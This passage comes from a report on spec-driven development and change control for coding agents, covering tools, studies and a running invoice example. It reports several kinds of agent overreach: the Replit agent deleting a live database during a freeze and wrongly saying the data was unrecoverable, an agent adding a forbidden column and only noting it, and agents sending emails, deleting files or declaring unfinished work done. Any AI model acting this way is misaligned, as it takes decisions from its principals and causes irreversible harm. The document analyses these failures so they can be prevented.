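Descriptions of these tools go out of date quickly. Grabowski, citing a 2025 survey of the tools, classifies Kiro as spec-first and writes that its users delete the spec once a feature is complete. Agarwal and colleagues read Kiro's documentation in October 2026 and found instructions to keep one spec per feature and update it.

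OpenSpec has the most explicit procedure for keeping a spec current. It stores one lasting spec for each capability, its word for a feature or other part of the system, and an agent does not edit that file while it works. A change goes through these steps:

1. The developer and the agent create a folder for the change. It holds the proposal, the design, the tasks and one or more change specs, which list only the differences, under headings such as "added requirements".
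2. The agent carries out the tasks.
3. If the developer asks for it, the tool checks the code against the change.
4. The tool merges the change specs into the lasting specs.
5. It moves the folder to an archive, where anyone can look up what changed.

If finance switched from CSV to Excel, the change spec would contain the new R1. After the merge, the lasting spec for the invoice export would require an Excel file, and the archive would still show that the company once wanted a CSV.

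R3 and R4 fit this procedure less well because they limit how the agent may do the work rather than describe what the export does. If the company puts R3 in the lasting spec, the ban applies to every later change to the export, though it may have been meant only for this project. If R3 stays in the change folder, it goes into the archive, and the next agent has little reason to look there. Somebody who knows why the company imposed R3 has to decide where it belongs.

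Agents write most of these documents. Nearly all of the 21 practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed had an agent draft the spec, then corrected it. A few wrote specs themselves, mainly for the work they were least sure about. The agent might start from a product manager's document, an interview in which it asked the questions, or existing code, which it read to work out what the program already did.

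### The laboratories' advice for long runs

Anthropic and OpenAI recommend similar files for work too long for one context window. In Anthropic's 2025 post on harnesses for long-running agents, the agent uses its first session to expand the request into a long list of features, each marked as not yet working and listed with steps for checking it. It also starts a file of progress notes. In every later session, the agent reads the notes and commit history, picks one unfinished feature, builds and tests it, saves the work and updates the notes.

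Anthropic designed this routine to address two failures. Some agents tried to build the whole program at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. Others looked at a partly built program in a later session and declared it finished. The list helps with both because it breaks the work into pieces and shows which remain.

OpenAI's guidance for tasks that take Codex several hours relies on a single plan that the agent revises as it works. The plan has sections for progress, unexpected findings and decisions, and it should be complete enough for a newcomer to continue the work using only the plan and the repository.

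Both methods let an agent recover what it did and what it planned to do next, but they protect the principal's own wording less well. In Anthropic's method, the agent writes the feature list from a short request, so its guesses about what the principal wants go on the list as features like any others. Anthropic tells the agent to change only the mark on each feature and never its description, but agents sometimes break written rules. A prohibition such as R3 is also easy to leave off a list of features to build.

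### How developers use their specs

Agarwal and colleagues made the broadest study so far of how specs are used outside the toolmakers' demonstrations. Eight of their 21 interviewees had built and released a tool of this kind. The other 13, whom the study calls tool users, used other people's tools or their own workflows with general-purpose agents. They also analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments, and 36,890 spec files from 266 public repositories that had attracted some interest and revised their specs at least ten times. More than three quarters of those files came from OpenSpec, so the figures describe it better than they describe the other tools.

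Eighteen of the 21 interviewees found that specs made agents more reliable. Users mentioned less debugging and rework, and larger tasks that needed less supervision. But the models improved over the same months, and the interviewees could not tell how much of the gain came from the specs. One thought prompting the agent directly worked much better than a detailed plan.

The most concrete comparison is a Reddit post by a team that had used specs for months. Its spec-driven runs typically took two to three times as many tokens and about twice as long as direct prompting, and the team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". This is weak evidence that specs don't help, because it comes from one team and gives no details of the tasks. The extra cost is easier to believe, because most of the tool users complained about token bills, and one of them put planning at 80% of the total. Agarwal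 and colleagues conclude that specs move cost from building to planning. Nobody in the study had measured whether teams recover that cost later by avoiding rework.

Developers also skip specs for small changes, bug fixes and emergencies, and an estimated 82% of the specs in the repositories concern new features. Skipping specs in these cases is a sensible way to save effort, but an emergency repair can change how the program behaves without anyone opening the spec.

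Most toolmakers advise people to limit the spec to what the program should do and put how it does it in another file, but users largely ignore this. From a language model's judgments of 1,000 sampled specs, researchers estimate that 77.6% contain implementation detail and that in 58.2% the detail fills at least a section. Users had reasons for including it, such as internal systems that an agent could not be expected to know. But three quarters of the specs with such detail name particular functions, files, data structures or software versions, so renaming a function can make the spec wrong even though the program behaves as before.

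Of all the spec files, 81.5% have only one recorded commit, but this is weak evidence that people write specs and never return to them. OpenSpec archives every finished change, and nobody needs to revise an archived change. Moving a file to the archive also cuts it off from its earlier history in the data. OpenSpec's lasting specs are better evidence because teams should keep them current. Of those, 47.4% have a single commit and 30.2% have three or more. Even a lasting spec with one commit may still be accurate if the feature never changed, so measuring how often specs go out of date would require comparing them with the code.

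Of the files with a recorded history, 98.3% have one author. This suggests that specs in public projects are mostly used by one developer working with an agent, although colleagues may have discussed them outside the repository. The interviewees who saw people understand each other better worked in the few organisations where developers and other staff exchanged specs. One product owner could see from the specs, for the first time, what the developers were doing.

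### Implementation drift and spec decay

Most of the interviewees had seen code and spec diverge, and Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. Suppose a spec requires the program to log users out after 30 minutes, but the code does it after 60. If the agent was supposed to use 30, that is implementation drift, and someone should correct the code. If the team later decided 60 was better and nobody updated the spec, that is spec decay, and someone should correct the spec.

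A check can't distinguish these two cases. A test that expects 30 minutes fails in both, and an agent that compares the two files finds the same mismatch. Telling them apart requires knowing who chose 60 and whether they had the authority to, which neither file records. A change history may not help either, because agents write most of the entries and tend to describe what changed without saying why.

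A wrong guess about which file to correct can do harm. Suppose an agent working on the invoice program notices that the code lets auditors run the export, while R2 allows only finance staff. If the company approved the auditors' access in a chat, changing the code to match R2 locks them out. If an earlier agent gave them access by mistake, rewriting R2 to match the code turns the mistake into policy. The agent should report the mismatch and leave both files alone until someone with the authority to decide has answered.

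Practitioners tended to fix whatever they blamed for the problem. Those who had seen implementation drift blamed their instructions or the model, and wrote down conventions they had taken for granted. Those who had seen spec decay shortened their specs or linked them to one another. The tools focus on the moment a change is finished, so people who wanted to catch later decay had to build their own checks. These were expensive, and one interviewee said a checking command worked about half the time.

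Decay is especially hard to catch when a change affects a spec that nobody was working on. One interviewee said that a small change might relate to ten other features. Finding those features is the old traceability problem, and agents make it larger by producing more specs in less time. Projects therefore still need trace links, even when they have many written specs.

### Whether better specs go with better software

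Claudino and colleagues looked for a connection between the quality of a project's specs and the quality of its software. They first developed EPIC, a framework with ten dimensions of spec quality, based on an international standard for requirements and the guidance of nine toolkits. Under EPIC, a requirement should, among other things, state only one obligation, give a way to check it, and mark any point that is still undecided. By that standard, R1 would be better if it named the columns and the date format, or noted that finance has yet to choose them.

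The researchers then scored the specs of 114 public repositories from 0 to 3 on each dimension, for a maximum of 30 points. To test four hypotheses, they correlated projects' scores with each outcome and compared the top third of projects with the bottom third. The figures for the two groups are medians. The table shows two of the six measures covered by the last hypothesis.

| Better specs go with... | Bottom third | Top third | Correlation | Where it held |
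|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: fewer bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.235 | −0.183 | Correlation only |
| H2: fewer security weaknesses per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.092 | −0.134 | Top against bottom only |
| H3: less complex code per 1,000 lines | 162.3 | 137.2 | −0.206 | Both |
| H4: a smaller share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 11.8% | −0.210 | Both |
| H4: more contributors | 3 | 12.5 | +0.201 | Both |

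All these correlations are weak. At a correlation of 0.2, differences in spec quality account for about 4% of the variation in a project's rank on the outcome (0.2² = 0.04). The tests were also one-sided, meaning they could detect a difference only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would double the p-values, leaving only the complexity result significant in both analyses.

The outcomes are rough measures too. The "bugs" are patterns that an automatic scanner flags as suspicious, and a scanner would not flag an invoice file that the tax program rejects. The measured share of bug fixes depends on how people word their commit messages.

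A larger problem is that an experienced team may produce both good specs and good code. Claudino and colleagues treat their results as suggestions for further study, and note that a project with many contributors may simply invest more in its specs. Every project in the sample had specs, so the study can't show whether projects do better with specs than without them.

Hill's study is far larger, covering 88,052 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) from 119 open-source repositories, and it directly tests whether spec-driven development reduces defects. However, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, Hill measures spec-driven development by signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document, or structured requirements in the description of the change. Human teams did these things long before agents did, so the results concern good habits in general and can't be applied to a spec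 that an agent reads before it starts.

In a small experiment reported in InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026), five experienced reviewers each examined two banking programs written by AI, one with the spec to hand and one without it. They found almost the same number of departures from the agreed design, averaging 5.6 with the spec and 5.4 without. With the spec, they could tie 81% of their findings to a particular requirement. Without it they could tie none, because they had no requirements to cite. Reviews took 48 minutes with the spec and 27 without. Reviewers without the spec often couldn't tell whether odd behaviour was intended. For example, someone who finds the extra database column needs to know about R3 to recognise it as a fault.

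### Making disagreement block the work

Grabowski's Spec Growth Engine tries to keep specs from going out of date without relying on people to notice. It gives each part of a program its own spec, which states what other parts may rely on, which parts it uses, how to check it, and which code files belong to it. Before each commit, a checker that uses no AI model compares the specs with the code. If the code in one part uses another part that its spec doesn't mention, the checker blocks the commit until someone changes either the code or the spec.

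This works because the comparison only covers which files use which others. A program can list those dependencies reliably, but it can't determine whether a sentence about behaviour is true. Changing 30 minutes to 60 doesn't alter the dependencies, so the structural comparison would find nothing, and only a test of the time limit would reveal the change. The same is true of the new column in the invoice table. In Grabowski's original design, promised behaviour without a test produces a warning but doesn't stop the commit.

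*Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a working version of the engine and tries it on a number-guessing game. An agent built the game from two specs, and the code passed all 43 tests and the structural check. A language model then compared the work with each statement in the written goal and found three statements that the work did not yet support. Two said that the game must keep nothing between runs and must never use the network, but no test checked either rule. The third described behaviour that neither spec mentioned. After a revision, the model found that no test would have failed if the secret number were always the same. The third review found no gaps, and by then there were 47 tests.

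Like R3, the two prohibitions had no code to link to. A review against the original goal exposed the gap, which neither the specs nor the tests had revealed.

The human typed six statements for the goal, a planning model proposed thirty, and the human kept them all. Most of the standard the model used to judge the game was therefore a model's elaboration of the request. The same model also filled every role, so it was reviewing its own work.

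Grabowski then gave the thirty-statement goal to two agents that worked on their own. One produced 130 tests and the other 229, and the reviewing model found no gaps in either result. These demonstrations used one tiny program, and no version was built without the engine for comparison. They show that the procedure runs and how it fails, but not whether it produces better software than ordinary tests and a careful reader.

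### Contradictions inside the record

Even a record that matches the code can contradict itself. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, Calboreanu (2026) had Claude audit the instructions for a system of seven agents that process software tickets. The instructions filled 7,152 lines in eight files. Nine rounds of checking and correcting found 51 inconsistencies, or about seven per thousand lines.

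The largest group, 12 of the 51, consisted of outdated references to the ticket system. Someone had decided that one agent should no longer create tickets but had updated only some of the text, which is a case of spec decay within the spec itself. In another fault, one agent had instructions to pass on a value called `priority_score`, while the next had instructions to expect `fix_priority`. Each file made sense by itself, so the mismatch could have gone unnoticed for a long time, and the audit did not find it until the eighth round.

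The nine rounds of the audit turned up 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 faults. In the first two rounds, the auditing agents read one file at a time, so they could not have seen conflicts between files, which made up 14 of the 51 faults. They read all eight files together only from the sixth round. Calboreanu did not test whether a single thorough pass would have found as many faults, so such an audit may not need nine rounds. Calboreanu also did not show that any of the faults had made the system fail.

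A follow-up suggests that current models are good at this kind of reading when the text is short. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each audited a 114-line set of instructions three times, looking for five planted faults. The OpenAI and Google models found all five every time, Anthropic's averaged 4.67 and xAI's found four. It is unknown whether they would do as well on 7,000 lines. A team with a growing folder of specs can still take the easy precaution of having a model read the files together and list the contradictions, as long as a person decides which statement is right.

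### The file or the thinking

Agarwal and colleagues raise the possibility that the spec file itself does little. Several of their interviewees worked out what they wanted by drafting a spec, or by reading the agent's draft and noticing what they had not decided. A developer who has done this gives better instructions even if the agent never opens the file. If that is the main benefit, any habit that makes people plan first would work as well, including the planning modes built into Claude Code and Cursor, and a team could throw its specs away.

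The InfoQ article reports a related result for models. On ten kinds of small programming task, two strong assistants succeeded 59% of the time when asked simply for code, 92% when they wrote a spec first, and 95% when they reasoned about unusual cases first without writing a spec. The reasoning therefore accounts for the whole gain. On a harder task, a banking program with twenty rules, a weaker model reached 23.8% whether it wrote code straight away or wrote a spec and code in one go, and 45% when it wrote the spec first and then built from it in a separate step. That comparison had only four runs per method, and the better method's second pass at the problem may explain the difference.

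In both cases the model did the thinking. A model could not work out R3 by reasoning, because the reason for it is another program that the agent has never seen. A principal who thinks the request through can include such facts, which makes the view of Agarwal and colleagues more plausible for real projects than these tests can show.

The evidence on lost instructions counts against this. In Chen's experiment on compaction, restoring one missing sentence was enough to stop GLM-5.1 from breaking a rule, although nobody had thought any harder about it. Thinking probably matters most for getting a requirement stated at all. The file probably matters more the longer the project runs, because in a single short session the agent still has the developer's messages in its context.

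Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle much of this. Developers would do the same tasks in one of three ways, repeated with different models:

- The developer writes a spec and the agent receives it.
- The developer writes a spec, but the agent never sees it.
- The developer writes no spec.

The file helps if the first group does better than the second, and the thinking helps if the second does better than the third. A fourth group of developers could hand over a good spec that someone else wrote and that they have not read, similar to what happens when a developer accepts an agent's draft unread. This group would show how much a file helps without the thinking.

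The result could depend on the task. Developers who have just written a spec will repeat much of it in their messages, so in a one-hour task, lacking the file would make little difference to the second group's agents. A fair test needs a task that spans several sessions, includes at least one compaction, and has at least one rule like R3 that the agent can't work out from the code.

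## Change control when the request itself changes

The third premise was that someone can keep the record current when the principal's wishes change, and change control is the procedure for doing so. Engineers designed it for teams that propose, assess and approve changes over days or weeks, but an agent can run into a conflict and write code that settles it within a minute.

### The procedure on the invoice project

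Suppose the agent starts on R2, which lets only finance staff run the export, and discovers that the program doesn't store which department anyone works in. The obvious fix is a new column in the staff table, but R3 says the database structure stays unchanged. Change control would deal with the conflict in six steps:

1. Baseline. The company has agreed on R1 to R4. This is version 1, and it stays in force until someone with authority replaces it.
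2. Change request. The agent writes down what it wants to change and why: "R2 depends on knowing who works in finance. Allow one new column, `department`, in the staff table."
3. Impact analysis. Someone works out what the change would affect. The second program that R3 protects never reads the staff table, so the new column should not disturb it. But the test for R3 will fail until someone adjusts it.
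4. Decision. The developer who asked for R3, rather than the head of finance, approves the request, refuses it or asks for an alternative.
5. Updated baseline. In version 2, R3 reads: "The database structure stays unchanged, except for a `department` column in the staff table." Someone updates the test and tells the agent about the new version.
6. Record. The project files both versions with the details of the decision. It keeps refusals too, or the next agent will make the same request.

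The new R3 deliberately permits only one column in one table, so the column the agent added to the invoice table in the earlier example would still be a breach.

An agent that has never heard of change control has four obvious ways to respond to the conflict.

The agent can stop, which keeps the database safe but leaves finance without its export. If the agent's final report is vague, it may be days before anyone learns that the work was waiting on one short decision.

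The agent can ask the principal and build the CSV file while it waits. A good question already contains most of the change request: the conflict, the proposed column, what else the column might affect, and the alternatives.

The agent can work around the conflict, for example by listing the names of the finance staff in a settings file. This meets both R2 and R3 on the day of delivery. Six months later, someone moves from finance to sales and can still run the export, because nobody knew the file needed updating. The agent has in effect decided that a person will maintain the list by hand, which finance never agreed to.

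Or the agent can add the column and mention it in its notes. The column happens to be harmless here, but the agent could not have been sure of that, and the developer who asked for R3 finds out only by reading the notes. By then other code may depend on the column, so refusing the change would take much more work than it would have an hour earlier.

Asking is the best of the four when someone can answer. If nobody can, an easily reversed workaround, prominently reported by the agent, is probably better than stopping. The column is the worst choice, even though it gives the tidiest program, because it takes the decision away from the person entitled to make it.

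### Working out what a change will affect

Researchers who examined 336 change tasks done by human teams at two software organisations found that tasks took more effort when their requirements kept changing and when the changed code was scattered over many places. They used the organisations' own records and interviewed developers about some of the tasks. The finding is still a correlation. If nobody understood a task well at the start, that might explain both the extra effort and the changing requirements.

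Impact analysis should save work by showing what a change involves before anyone agrees to it, but people are not very good at it. Lindvall and Sandahl (1998), in *How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change*, found that even experienced developers left out many of the parts that later had to change. Jørgensen and Sjøberg studied 54 software maintainers at a Norwegian company. The most experienced predicted maintenance problems no better than their colleagues, and a model with a single variable did better than the maintainers. Predicting problems is a slightly different task from listing the affected parts, but neither result supports leaving impact analysis to the most experienced person.

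Language models can help with one part of change control, finding the other requirements that a change affects. A word search does this badly. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a satellite system whose owner wants to replace SNMP, an older protocol for managing networks. The change affects one requirement because it describes network management, whether or not it names SNMP. Another mentions SNMP only because the system has to exchange data with other systems, so it can stay as it is.

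One research tool gives a language model the change request and the full list of requirements, and asks which ones the change affects. Models tend to overlook items in the middle of a long list, so the tool then repeats the question for the requirements the model did not pick. A final step filters the results. On an industrial dataset not used to develop the tool, it found 85.7% of the affected requirements, and an engineer had to review only 3.0% of all requirements. When the tool also looked up background knowledge about the field, it found 95.8% and the engineer had to review 3.4%.

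The tool did less well on three datasets from the car industry, where its precision averaged 41.33%, so nearly six in ten of the requirements it flagged were false alarms. *DRILS* (Etezadi, Darif and colleagues, 2026) reports that figure and presents a successor, in which two agents independently list the affected requirements, with reasons, and a third judges between them. The successor reached a precision of 76.3% and found 87.1% of the affected requirements.

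It also uses a graph of which requirements depend on which. When the researchers removed the graph, the F1 score fell from 81% to 77%. Few experiments isolate the effect of recorded links this cleanly, but the gain is modest and concerns links between requirements rather than links to code.

The company has only four requirements, so it can read them all. These tools make sense for specifications with hundreds of entries, and even there they answer only half of the question. In the invoice project, the danger of a new column comes from a second program that none of the four requirements mentions and that can be found only through the backward link from R3.

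### Who should approve a change

Many large organisations send important changes to a change advisory board, a committee outside the team that decides whether a change may go live. The best-known evidence against such boards comes from surveys by DORA, a Google research group. In *State of DevOps 2019*, respondents whose organisations required approval from an outside board or a senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that these organisations had fewer failed changes. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be top performers.

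The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against approval boards than it sounds, because some of the connection is built into the measure. DORA sorts respondents by how often they release software, how long a change takes to go live, how quickly they recover from failures and how many changes fail, and an approval board slows releases almost by definition. The finding about failed changes is stronger evidence, because the boards are meant to prevent failures. According to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, the book *Accelerate* (2018) also found that outside approval went with slower delivery and recovery, and had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. But the book draws on the same research programme, so it adds little independent support.

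All of this evidence was self-reported at a single point in time by people DORA recruited through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth. The direction of cause is also uncertain. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals, so some teams may have approval boards because they were failing, and the boards might look useless even if they helped.

A review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of changes that firms actually made in 2019 gives a more mixed picture. According to Out-Law News, 1.6% of technology changes caused an incident, and 3.8% of major changes did. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that boards approved more than 90% of the major changes in the review, and that at some firms the board had not rejected any. The regulator questioned whether such boards were effective. A high approval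 rate doesn't settle the matter, since people may fix or drop weak proposals before submitting them. The FCA also found that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes, which counts against abolishing oversight.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague review each change during the work, with automatic tests to catch mistakes early. The change approval board would keep the business decisions that need senior approval, such as whether to launch sooner at a higher risk. The guide also warns against treating all changes alike, because reviewers then have too little attention for the risky ones.

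This advice applies only partly to agents. Most of the approvals in these studies concern whether finished work may go live. Approving a changed requirement means deciding whether the company still wants what it asked for, and a colleague who reviews code can't decide that for finance. The preference for an approver close to the matter still applies. The developer who asked for R3 can judge the new column in minutes, while a committee would first need someone to explain the second program. Keeping the number of questions small also matters, because people who receive too many soon approve without reading.

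### Agents whose users change their minds

Once a principal has changed a requirement, the agent has to work from the new version and ignore the old one. Both are usually still in the conversation. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tested how well models manage this. They treat the user's wishes as a set of goals, *G*, which each message can change in one of three ways:

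- Add *g*: *G* becomes *G* ∪ {*g*}
- Delete *g*: *G* becomes *G* \ {*g*}
- Replace *g* with *g*′: *G* becomes (*G* \ {*g*}) ∪ {*g*′}

In the invoice project, switching from CSV to Excel replaces one goal with another, and lifting the ban on new packages removes a goal. The researchers took tasks with checkable answers, such as programming problems and database queries, and turned each into a dialogue that ends with the original task. In these dialogues, a simulated user makes requests and later replaces or withdraws them. The researchers kept a withdrawn request only if following it would change the grade.

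Eight models each completely solved between 58% and 64% of 125 tasks when they received the final task in a single message, but between 18% and 26% when they had to work out the same task from the dialogues with the most changes. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59.2% to 18.4%, and GPT-5.4 from 60.8% to 22.4%.

Long dialogues are harder in general, so the researchers ran a control with one model, Qwen3.5-122B. The user stated the whole task at the start, then sent enough messages confirming that nothing had changed to match the number of turns in the dialogue with changes. The model scored 0.734 out of 1 in this control, compared with 0.778 when the whole task came in a single message and 0.469 in the dialogue with changes. Length therefore explains little of the overall loss, although it explains all of the loss on the 21 maths problems, where the model scored 0.667 in both long versions.

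The control doesn't prove that outdated wishes cause the rest, because it gives the entire task in the first message, while the other dialogues also reveal the task gradually. Gradual requests can hurt an agent's work even when nobody withdraws anything. Zhang and colleagues also found that agents often left deleted goals out of their answers. When a task required a function call, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong place.

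Their fix, StateForge, resembles an automatic version of the updated baseline. After each user message, a model revises a list of what the user still wants, removing anything the user has replaced or withdrawn and any conclusions based on it. The agent sees this list just before the latest message. The table shows average scores for Qwen3.5-122B on dialogues with a medium number of changes.

| What the model worked from | Average score (0–1) |
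|---|---|
| Final task in one message | 0.778 |
| Dialogue only | 0.367 |
| Dialogue with rolling summaries | 0.354 |
| Dialogue with compaction | 0.392 |
| Dialogue with StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| Dialogue with a perfectly correct list | 0.549 |

StateForge recovered about a quarter of the loss: (0.467 − 0.367) ÷ (0.778 − 0.367) = 24%. Even a perfect list recovered only 44%, so the old messages seem to keep interfering while they remain in view. If that is right, starting a new session from the updated spec, without the old conversation, might work better than adding a corrected list to a long chat, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

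A rerun compared StateForge with ordinary recaps of the conversation that used as many model calls and as much text. StateForge scored 0.428 and a neutral recap 0.441, a difference well within chance. The benefit may come from restating the current request in any form. Another experiment, with 100 tool-use tasks such as arranging deliveries, also suggests this. When the user changed their mind, the average score fell from 0.697 to 0.594, but it was 0.720 when the user also restated the complete final request at the end. The agent fully completed 19% of tasks in all three versions, so the restatement helped with partial success only. Still, a full restatement takes the principal one message, and asking for it before an agent does anything important is an easy habit to adopt.

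### Different routes to the same specification

In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether it matters how a spec reached its final form. For each of five changes from real open-source projects, they wrote several request histories that ended in exactly the same requirements. One history stated the requirements directly. The others stated them twice, split them over several messages, replaced an earlier version, or withdrew a temporary one. The agent read the whole history before writing any code, so it had no outdated code of its own to deal with.

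In one task, a program looks up passwords and other secrets. If a required secret is missing, the program must report an error, but if an optional secret is missing, it may return a default value. An agent that received these rules directly followed them correctly. In another run, the same agent first read a request for the old behaviour, then a message replacing that request with the same rules. It kept the old behaviour for required secrets.

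On average, the route made almost no difference. Agents met all the final requirements in 78.8% of runs with the direct version and 78.7% with the others. But Wu and colleagues also matched runs by the same agent on the same task. In 35 of the 100 matched groups where the agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one of the other four.

Much of that could be luck. An agent with a 78.7% chance of passing every run, whatever the history, would fail at least one of four further runs 62% of the time (1 − 0.787⁴ ≈ 0.62). The actual chances vary by task and agent, which would lower that figure, but the 35 failures still don't show by themselves that agents are sensitive to the route. Testing that would require giving agents the direct version five times and counting how often a failure follows a success. The breakdown also fits luck better than confusion about old requirements,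 since stating the requirements twice led to 19 failures and replacing an earlier version led to only eight.

Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent should write a ledger before it edits anything, giving each requirement a fixed identifier, a scope, and a status such as active, replaced or withdrawn. They did not test this, and the result with StateForge suggests that a plain restatement might work as well for the agent. But a ledger is also useful because people can check it. It should also record what a withdrawal means. If the company withdraws R1, the agent no longer has to produce a CSV file, but it may not be clear whether finance would mind having one. Wu and colleagues likewise say that a request that no longer applies does not automatically become a prohibition.

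### Adding requirements as the work proceeds

Many changes only add to the request. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of giving agents 61 such tasks from 34 repositories. The user stated every requirement at the start, added requirements in two to eight stages, or added them in stages and also reported failures, with at most two corrections per stage. The final requirements and tests were the same in all three. The table shows the share of tasks that passed every check at the end.

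| How the user delegated the task | All 12 models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| In stages, with corrections | 64.1% | 72.1% |

Gradual requests helped in the experiment by Feng and colleagues, unlike in the one by Yan and colleagues. This may be because Feng and colleagues used a handful of clear stages instead of dozens of small requests. Each stage also gave the agent another chance to work on the program, while an agent that received everything at the start had one session. Finally, the evaluator left out of its requests anything that already worked, and a user who does this is doing part of the agent's checking.

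Agents implemented 77.3% of genuinely new requirements on the first attempt but were much worse at recovering from failure. Only 15.4% of failed stages became fully correct within two corrections after the user reported the problems. When the researchers rechecked previously passed requirements at a later stage, 11.4% failed. Allowing corrections raised token use per run by 47.2%.

For change control, the most important limit of this study is that nobody withdraws or replaces a requirement, so the record only has to grow. Together with the results of Zhang and colleagues, this suggests that a principal who wants to add a feature can safely just ask for it, while one who wants to replace something should say exactly what no longer applies. The studies used different tasks, so this is a reasonable guess rather than a measured difference.

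### Setting limits before the work starts

A project can also settle in advance which changes need a decision. Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, tested what they call a boundary contract. It is a file that sorts the parts of a repository into four groups for one particular task:

- files the agent may edit
- files it may read but should leave alone
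- files it is expected to change, such as a test that the request doesn't mention
- files it must not touch

In the invoice project, the files that define the database would belong to the last group, which makes R3 much more concrete. Finance would not have to write the contract. In the study, a separate agent wrote it from prepared notes on the repository's structure and the usual kinds of changes.

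Researchers at KPMG in South Korea gave the same Codex-based agent 40 maintenance tasks in a company's repository, once with the contract and once without.

| Result over 40 tasks | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Expected edits the agent left out | 62 | 34 |
| Unnecessary edits | 56 | 22 |
| Tasks with all required tests | 11 | 26 |
| Fully acceptable results | 9 | 18 |

A contract tells the agent both what to leave alone and where to look, and knowing where to look might explain the improvement by itself. Eun and colleagues therefore examined the 21 tasks in which both versions of the agent edited at least one of the same files. Unnecessary edits still fell from 29 to 9, and fully acceptable results rose from 7 to 11. This makes it more likely that the limits themselves helped, but the two versions may still have found different files beyond those they shared. Each version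 also attempted each task only once, and the researchers judged the results by reading the code, with a model's help, instead of running the full set of tests.

Some attempts failed because the contract was too narrow. An agent that needs a file outside its limits is in the same position as the one that needs a `department` column. Eun and colleagues list three possible rules for this case: the agent may never cross the boundary, it may ask a person or another agent to extend it, or it may extend the boundary itself and record why. They did not test which works best. The last rule is the same as the "change it and note it" response. It may be acceptable for a forgotten test file, but an agent about to break R3 will usually have a reason too, so limits it can extend whenever it has a reason don't bind it in the cases that matter.

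### Written rules and enforced rules

The contract in that study was only text, so nothing would have stopped the agent from editing the files it was told to leave alone. An incident in July 2025 showed the risk. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with the agent on Replit, a platform that also runs the finished program. He had declared a freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing without his permission. According to his posts on X, the agent nevertheless ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

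The agent said it had panicked, but this is poor evidence of the cause, since a model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without access to what led to it. The cause hardly matters for preventing a repeat. The freeze was a rule about who decides, and it existed only as an instruction. The agent's connection could delete the live data, so the data was safe only as long as the agent complied. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. With the databases separated, an agent that forgets, misreads or overrides a freeze can damage only a copy.

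Permissions can enforce two of the four requirements in the invoice project. For R3, the company can give the agent a database account that can read and write rows but not alter tables. For R4, it can block the installation of new packages. R1 and R2 describe what the finished export should do, and no permission can guarantee that.

Permissions also give the decision to the right person. If only the developer who asked for R3 has an account that can alter tables, the developer approves the `department` column by adding it, and the agent can't add it first and mention it later. The agent might still work around the restriction by writing "finance" into an existing field meant for comments, which leaves the structure unchanged but could confuse every program that reads the field. Blocked agents therefore need a quick way to reach somebody who can approve the change, because if the developer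 takes three days to answer, the agent will probably use the comments field.

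## Scope creep and how it can be detected

Limiting the agent to a database account that cannot alter tables would not have stopped it from building the feature that e-mails the export to the outside accountants, because it needed only its ordinary permission to edit code. None of the four requirements forbids e-mail, either. In cases like this, somebody has to notice that the project has grown.

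### Three kinds of scope creep

A project can grow without a decision in three ways:

- Added wishes: the principal keeps asking for more. Finance mentions in a chat that it would like to filter the export by customer, then that a PDF version would be handy, and nobody reconsiders the deadline.
- Unrequested extras: the worker builds something that nobody asked for, such as the e-mail feature.
- Unauthorised actions: the worker does something it had no permission to do. For example, the agent tries out the e-mail feature by sending real invoices to the accountants, or deletes old exports to free up disk space.

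An added request is no longer scope creep once someone with authority approves it as a change to the baseline. When an agent adds unrequested extras or takes unauthorised actions, both count as overreach, which occurred in 10.20% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found in real sessions. The two need different checks because an extra is still in the code at review, while a sent e-mail or a deleted file may leave no trace there.

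A change can also have no matching requirement without being scope creep. Suppose the invoice program opens only pages that appear in a central list. The agent has to add the export page to that list, although R1 to R4 don't mention the list, because otherwise nobody could use the export.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, use three tests to tell such supporting changes from overreach. Did the task strictly require the action? Would a reasonable user be surprised or annoyed to see it? Did it cross a limit that the user had stated? Applied to the invoice project, the tests give these results:

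| Change | Necessary? | Surprising? | Crosses a stated limit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the export page to the central list | Yes | No | No | Supporting change |
| Correcting a spelling mistake on another page | No | Hardly | No | Trivial extra, worth a mention |
| E-mailing the export to the accountants | No | Yes | No | Scope creep |
| Adding a `department` column to make R2 work | Arguably | Perhaps | Yes, R3 | Needs a decision |

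It makes sense to check the stated limits first, because a change can be necessary and still forbidden, like the `department` column.

### Evidence from human projects

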